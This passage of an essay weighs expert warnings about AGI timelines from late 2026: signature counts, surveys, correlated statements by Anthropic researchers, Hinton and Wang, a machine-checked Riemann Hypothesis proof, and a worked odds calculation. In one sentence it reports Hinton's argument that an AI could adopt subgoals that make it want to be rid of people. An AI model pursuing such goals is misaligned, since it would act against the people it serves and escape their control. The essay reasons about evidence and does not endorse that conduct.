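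The number of signatures is hard to interpret because organisers rarely publish how many people they asked. More than 300 AI scientists signed the 2023 statement, which would be about three-quarters of those asked if the organisers had contacted 400, but only about 3% if they had contacted 10,000. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording, been forbidden to sign by their employer, or never opened the email.

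Surveys have the same weakness, but their response rates indicate how large it could be. When AI Impacts published a survey with a response rate of 15%, a reader objected that unconcerned researchers might not have bothered to open it. Nobody can calculate a response rate for a petition on a public website, because everyone with an internet connection was in a sense invited to sign.

Even if organisers published the number of refusals, the number of signatories would be weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. AI Impacts' 2024 survey showed that many AI researchers already take the danger seriously, so a determined organiser could find 300 signatories whether AGI was four years away or forty. A change in the share of people who sign would be more informative. If the organisers took the same statement to the same people every year and the share rose from 20% to 60%, something would have persuaded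 them, and a listener could ask what it was.

### The warnings of late 2026

A listener can avoid most double-counting by asking what each person relied on. Unpublished results are new to the public. An expert may read public trends better than most people can, but the trends themselves aren't new. Other people's opinions are new only if those people haven't already spoken.

| Warning | Claim about time | Main basis | New evidence about dates |
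| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger, September | Over 10% risk within a decade | Work inside Anthropic, partly published | A little |
| Marks, September | Extinction "could happen in the next few years" | Colleagues' opinions | A little |
| Hinton on the BBC, September | Danger perhaps 10 years away or less | Unexplained | A little |
| Hinton on Congress, autumn | "Maybe a year" left to act | Unexplained | Almost none |
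| Wang, November | Superintelligence "is arriving" | A rival's published proof and public trends | Almost none |

Hubinger came closest to reporting inside information. He said that current models posed little risk of extinction, but he worried that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. He added that this improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected, "as we have said", which shows that Anthropic had already made the point in public. His reply confirmed that someone who sees the work took the point seriously, but he gave no new measurement. MyJoyOnline noted that he also didn't explain how extinction would happen.

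Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added in the same exchange that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Outsiders couldn't have known this, and it would be good evidence if senior staff worry because they see more of the results. But they may worry because they joined early, when the company mostly attracted people who already feared AI. Marks and Hubinger also share an employer, the same internal models and presumably many conversations, so their warnings must be highly correlated. OpenAI's leaders are a better second source. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that only days earlier, Sam Altman and others had described AI as entering a frightening phase. It also reported that nobody was calling AI "an imminent high-level threat", and that the insiders meant that progress had been faster than they thought possible and AI would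 soon be able to improve itself.

When Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year", he meant the time left to act before it was too late, as Common Dreams reported it, rather than the time until AGI. Like any call to prepare, his warning depends on how long the action takes as well as how far off the danger is. If a law takes one year to have any effect, "maybe a year" implies that the danger is two years away. If writing the law, building an agency and reaching an agreement with China would take seven years, it implies eight. He apparently gave neither figure, so a listener can't work out the date. His briefing for senators on 16 September didn't help with this either. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his argument that an AI could adopt subgoals that make it want to be rid of people. That explains how a powerful enough AI might become dangerous,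 but not when AI will be that powerful.

Wang's statement deserves more attention because he gave his reasons. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps between models and people "are no longer intelligence" but know-how, "plumbing and experimentation". *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) and other reports describe his argument roughly as follows. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest questions in a school mathematics competition, which need more raw ability than most office work. It still couldn't do most office work, because it lacked know-how and couldn't work independently. Over the next two years those weaknesses shrank. Then a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for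 167 years. Wang concludes that, since AI research is less demanding than that proof, AI will soon be able to do it and improve itself.

The checking of the proof is a good example of agreement that adds evidence. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two groups of Lean experts certified it a day later, using several checking programs written in different programming languages. A bug in one of these programs is unlikely to appear in the others, so their errors have a low correlation and each additional check adds evidence.

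The inference from the proof to a date for AGI is much less secure. A model can use a computer to check a proof, but no program can check a research plan in the same way, and experiments take time however clever the researcher is. Claude also had help from Alpöge, who directed the project towards a promising approach before Claude outpaced him, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Another reason for caution is that, by Wang's account, the models had impressive raw ability two years before they became generally useful. A date for AGI depends mostly on how long the remaining know-how and plumbing will take, which he didn't estimate.

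People could learn whatever the proof shows about AGI from the proof itself. Wang ran a laboratory with powerful unreleased models, but the evidence he cited was already public, and most of it came from other companies. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes a second post in which he conceded that the leaders of other laboratories had already said much of what he was saying. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reports that Musk announced on the day of Wang's first post that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". Musk had been praising the proof the day before. The two men spoke within hours of each other, and both were looking at the same proof, which is 17 million lines of code long.

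Some invented figures show how much the five warnings in the table might add up to. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for AGI within five years, which is generous for at least two of them. A listener who began at 10% and treated the warnings as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and arrive at 46%. If the warnings have a correlation of 0.6, they count as about 1.5 independent warnings, and the listener should arrive at about 17%. Someone who had already revised their estimate after reading about Anthropic's research and the Riemann proof should raise it by less.
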